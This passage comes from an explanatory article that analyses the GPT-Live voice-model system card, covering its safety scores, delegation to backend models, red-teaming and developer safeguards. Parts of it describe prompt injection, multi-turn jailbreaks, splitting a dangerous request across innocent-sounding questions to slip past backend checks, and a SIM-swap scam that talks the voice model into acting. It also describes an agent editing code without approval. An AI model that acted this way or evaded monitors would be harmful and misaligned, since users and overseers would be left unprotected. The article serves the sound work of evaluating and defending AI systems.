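| Hate | Not reported | Not reported | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | Not reported | Not reported | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

The card doesn't define these scores. In an earlier report on sensitive conversations with GPT-5, OpenAI describes similar tests in which a language model checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policies. So a score of 0.97 probably means 97% of the replies were acceptable. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* treats the scores as the share of harmful prompts that GPT-Live flagged, but OpenAI was grading the replies.

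If so, GPT-Live-1 gave 3 unsafe replies per 100 real prompts about illicit behaviour, compared with 26 for the older model. These rates don't describe everyday use, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts for both sets.

The choice of prompts also favours GPT-Live. OpenAI built the set of real prompts around cases where the Advanced Voice Mode models had not given ideal responses, and almost any new model would do better on some of these.

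That makes the result for emotional reliance, or unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, more notable. On real prompts, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82, down from 0.88. The mini version's score for sexual content also fell, from 0.97 to 0.95. OpenAI notes that neither decline was statistically significant.

The card doesn't give the number of prompts. If we treat the two models' results as independent, a six-point drop would normally be significant with about 270 prompts or more, so OpenAI probably used fewer. With 100 prompts, for example, the result would be consistent with anything from a 16-point decline to a 4-point improvement. The test therefore can't rule out a substantial decline.

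On synthetic prompts about emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 improved from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI says real prompts often have longer histories, more ambiguity and users who keep trying to steer the model, while synthetic ones target clearly defined risks. It says failures on real prompts can also be subtler and less severe. Attachment usually develops over many conversations, so even the real prompts may not capture much of it. OpenAI planned to monitor emotional reliance over a longer period after launch.

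The real-prompt test may also have missed cues in the speaker's voice. OpenAI transcribed the recordings before it generated the replies, and the card doesn't make clear whether GPT-Live received the audio or the transcript. In the synthetic test, GPT-Live did receive audio, but a generated voice may not sound like a person in distress.

### What a joint score can't separate

OpenAI ran these tests with delegation switched on, to match how people use ChatGPT. This is the right way to estimate what users will hear, because it includes the hand-over and the voice model's wording of the result. But it doesn't measure how safe either model is by itself.

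Suppose the voice model delegates 80 of 100 prompts about illicit behaviour to the backend, which handles them all safely. If the voice model answers the other 20 itself and gets three wrong, the pair scores 0.97, but the voice model scores 0.85 on the prompts it answered. The pair would also score 0.97 if the voice model handled 80 prompts safely and the backend got three of the other 20 wrong. A safer backend would raise the pair's score in the second case but not in the first.

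OpenAI doesn't say how many test prompts GPT-Live delegated or which backend it used. The voice model probably answers many questions about loneliness or low mood itself, because they don't need a search or a calculation. If so, the backend's safety training contributes least in emotional reliance and mental health, the two categories where GPT-Live-1 scored lowest.

OpenAI had internal and external testers red team the models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They tested in several languages and without the system-level checks, so the checks couldn't hide weaknesses in the training. The testers started before the models had any safety training and did two more rounds as OpenAI improved the models. They tried childlike voices, scams and distorted audio, and tried to make GPT-Live identify a speaker, among other things.

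The early results led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The models already followed its policies on voice cloning and impersonation. OpenAI concludes that its fixes were robust, but it gives no success rates for the attacks and doesn't say whether the testers had delegation switched on.

The July scores also don't apply to the models now in ChatGPT, since OpenAI has replaced both earlier models. GPT-Live-1.1 has a separate system card.

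### The "High" risk level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for AI abilities that could cause severe harm. It tracks three categories: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). A model that OpenAI treats as High in any of these categories needs stronger safeguards.

According to the July card, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither voice model could plausibly be High in any category "when operating without delegation". The card supports this with arguments rather than test results. OpenAI didn't test the voice models for self-improvement because they were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several intelligence tests. This reasoning holds only if GPT-5.5 Thinking is itself below High for self-improvement. On cybersecurity, OpenAI notes that the voice models couldn't run code and had few tools of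 their own.

Delegation lets the voice models draw on much stronger ones. According to the *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card*, GPT-5.5 Instant is the first Instant model that OpenAI treats as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. This model was the backend for GPT-Live-1 mini at launch, so even free users talking to ChatGPT could reach a model treated as High.

OpenAI therefore relies on the backend's safeguards for these risks. If the voice model isn't capable enough to give serious help with a biological weapon, that help would have to come from the backend, which can refuse. OpenAI said it released GPT-5.5, the stronger of the two launch backends, with its "strongest set of safeguards to date". GPT-Live also has automated monitors for biological and chemical risks that can interrupt or end a call. The monitors can also degrade the service for people who repeatedly abuse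 it, and OpenAI can take action against those users.

The backend can detect a dangerous request only if it receives enough of the conversation. A user could spread the request over several innocent-sounding questions, some of which the voice model would answer itself. The monitors might be more likely to detect this because they follow the conversation as it happens.

OpenAI promised to review its cybersecurity safeguards before giving the voice models more tools. In September, it connected voice conversations to plugins. If the backend operates the plugins, as the design suggests, then the voice model has gained no tools of its own and the July reasoning still applies.

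Each new backend needs its own safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card from 7 October, covers several subjects that have no separate results in the July GPT-Live card. One is prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains hidden instructions meant to take control of the model. Another is a jailbreak spread over several turns, in which a user gradually talks the model out of refusing. The card also has sections on users under 18 and on how the models behave when a search tool is broken. All of these could arise in a spoken conversation, but good results for the backend wouldn't show that GPT-Live accurately relays the backend's refusals and warnings.

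### When developers choose the backend

In ChatGPT, OpenAI runs both models and can add safeguards to each. With client delegation, a developer can connect GPT-Live to another company's model, and 凤凰网 reports that developers can choose the backend for GPT-Live-1.1 too. The chosen model then handles delegated work with whatever safety training it received. OpenAI's July scores can't show how safe such a combination is, even if the voice model is the same.

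The developer also has to prevent harmful actions, since OpenAI leaves permissions and confirmations to the application. For example, a fraudster could ask a phone company to move someone else's number to a new SIM card, and then receive the security codes that person's bank sends. The application should refuse to make the change until the caller has proved who they are, even if they have convinced GPT-Live.

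Developers can add their own checks by having the application read the transcript during the call. For the SIM card, the process could go like this:

1. The caller gives the wrong security answer but keeps asking for the change, and a small model reading the transcript notices.
2. The application blocks changes to that number.
3. It instructs GPT-Live to drop the request, explain briefly that it can't help, and wait for the caller.
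4. It deals with any related work that the backend has already started.

If the application did only the third step, GPT-Live could decline while the backend still moved the number, because the instruction doesn't stop work already running. With Responses delegation, the instruction doesn't change the developer's instructions to the backend either.

Timing such a check is hard because the transcript arrives in fragments. A caller who says "cancel my contract" may go on to say "if the price goes up again". If the application reacts to the first few words, it may block a harmless request, but if it waits for the whole sentence, GPT-Live may already have started to reply. The application can avoid some of this trouble by redirecting the conversation early but deciding whether to allow an action only when the backend requests it.

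With Responses delegation, the backend can request to operate a computer, run commands on the developer's own machine or edit files. The application carries out these actions and can refuse them. When the backend operates a computer, the application may also have to acknowledge safety warnings before work continues.

For businesses that don't want to build all this themselves, OpenAI sells Presence, a service that uses GPT-Live-1 for voice. OpenAI says Presence's agents can take approved actions and pass a conversation to a person when necessary.

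The Codex sample in the same announcement also configures the coding agent never to ask for approval, which is reasonable while its access is read-only. If a developer let the agent edit files without changing the approval setting, a misheard sentence could lead it to change the code without anyone's approval.
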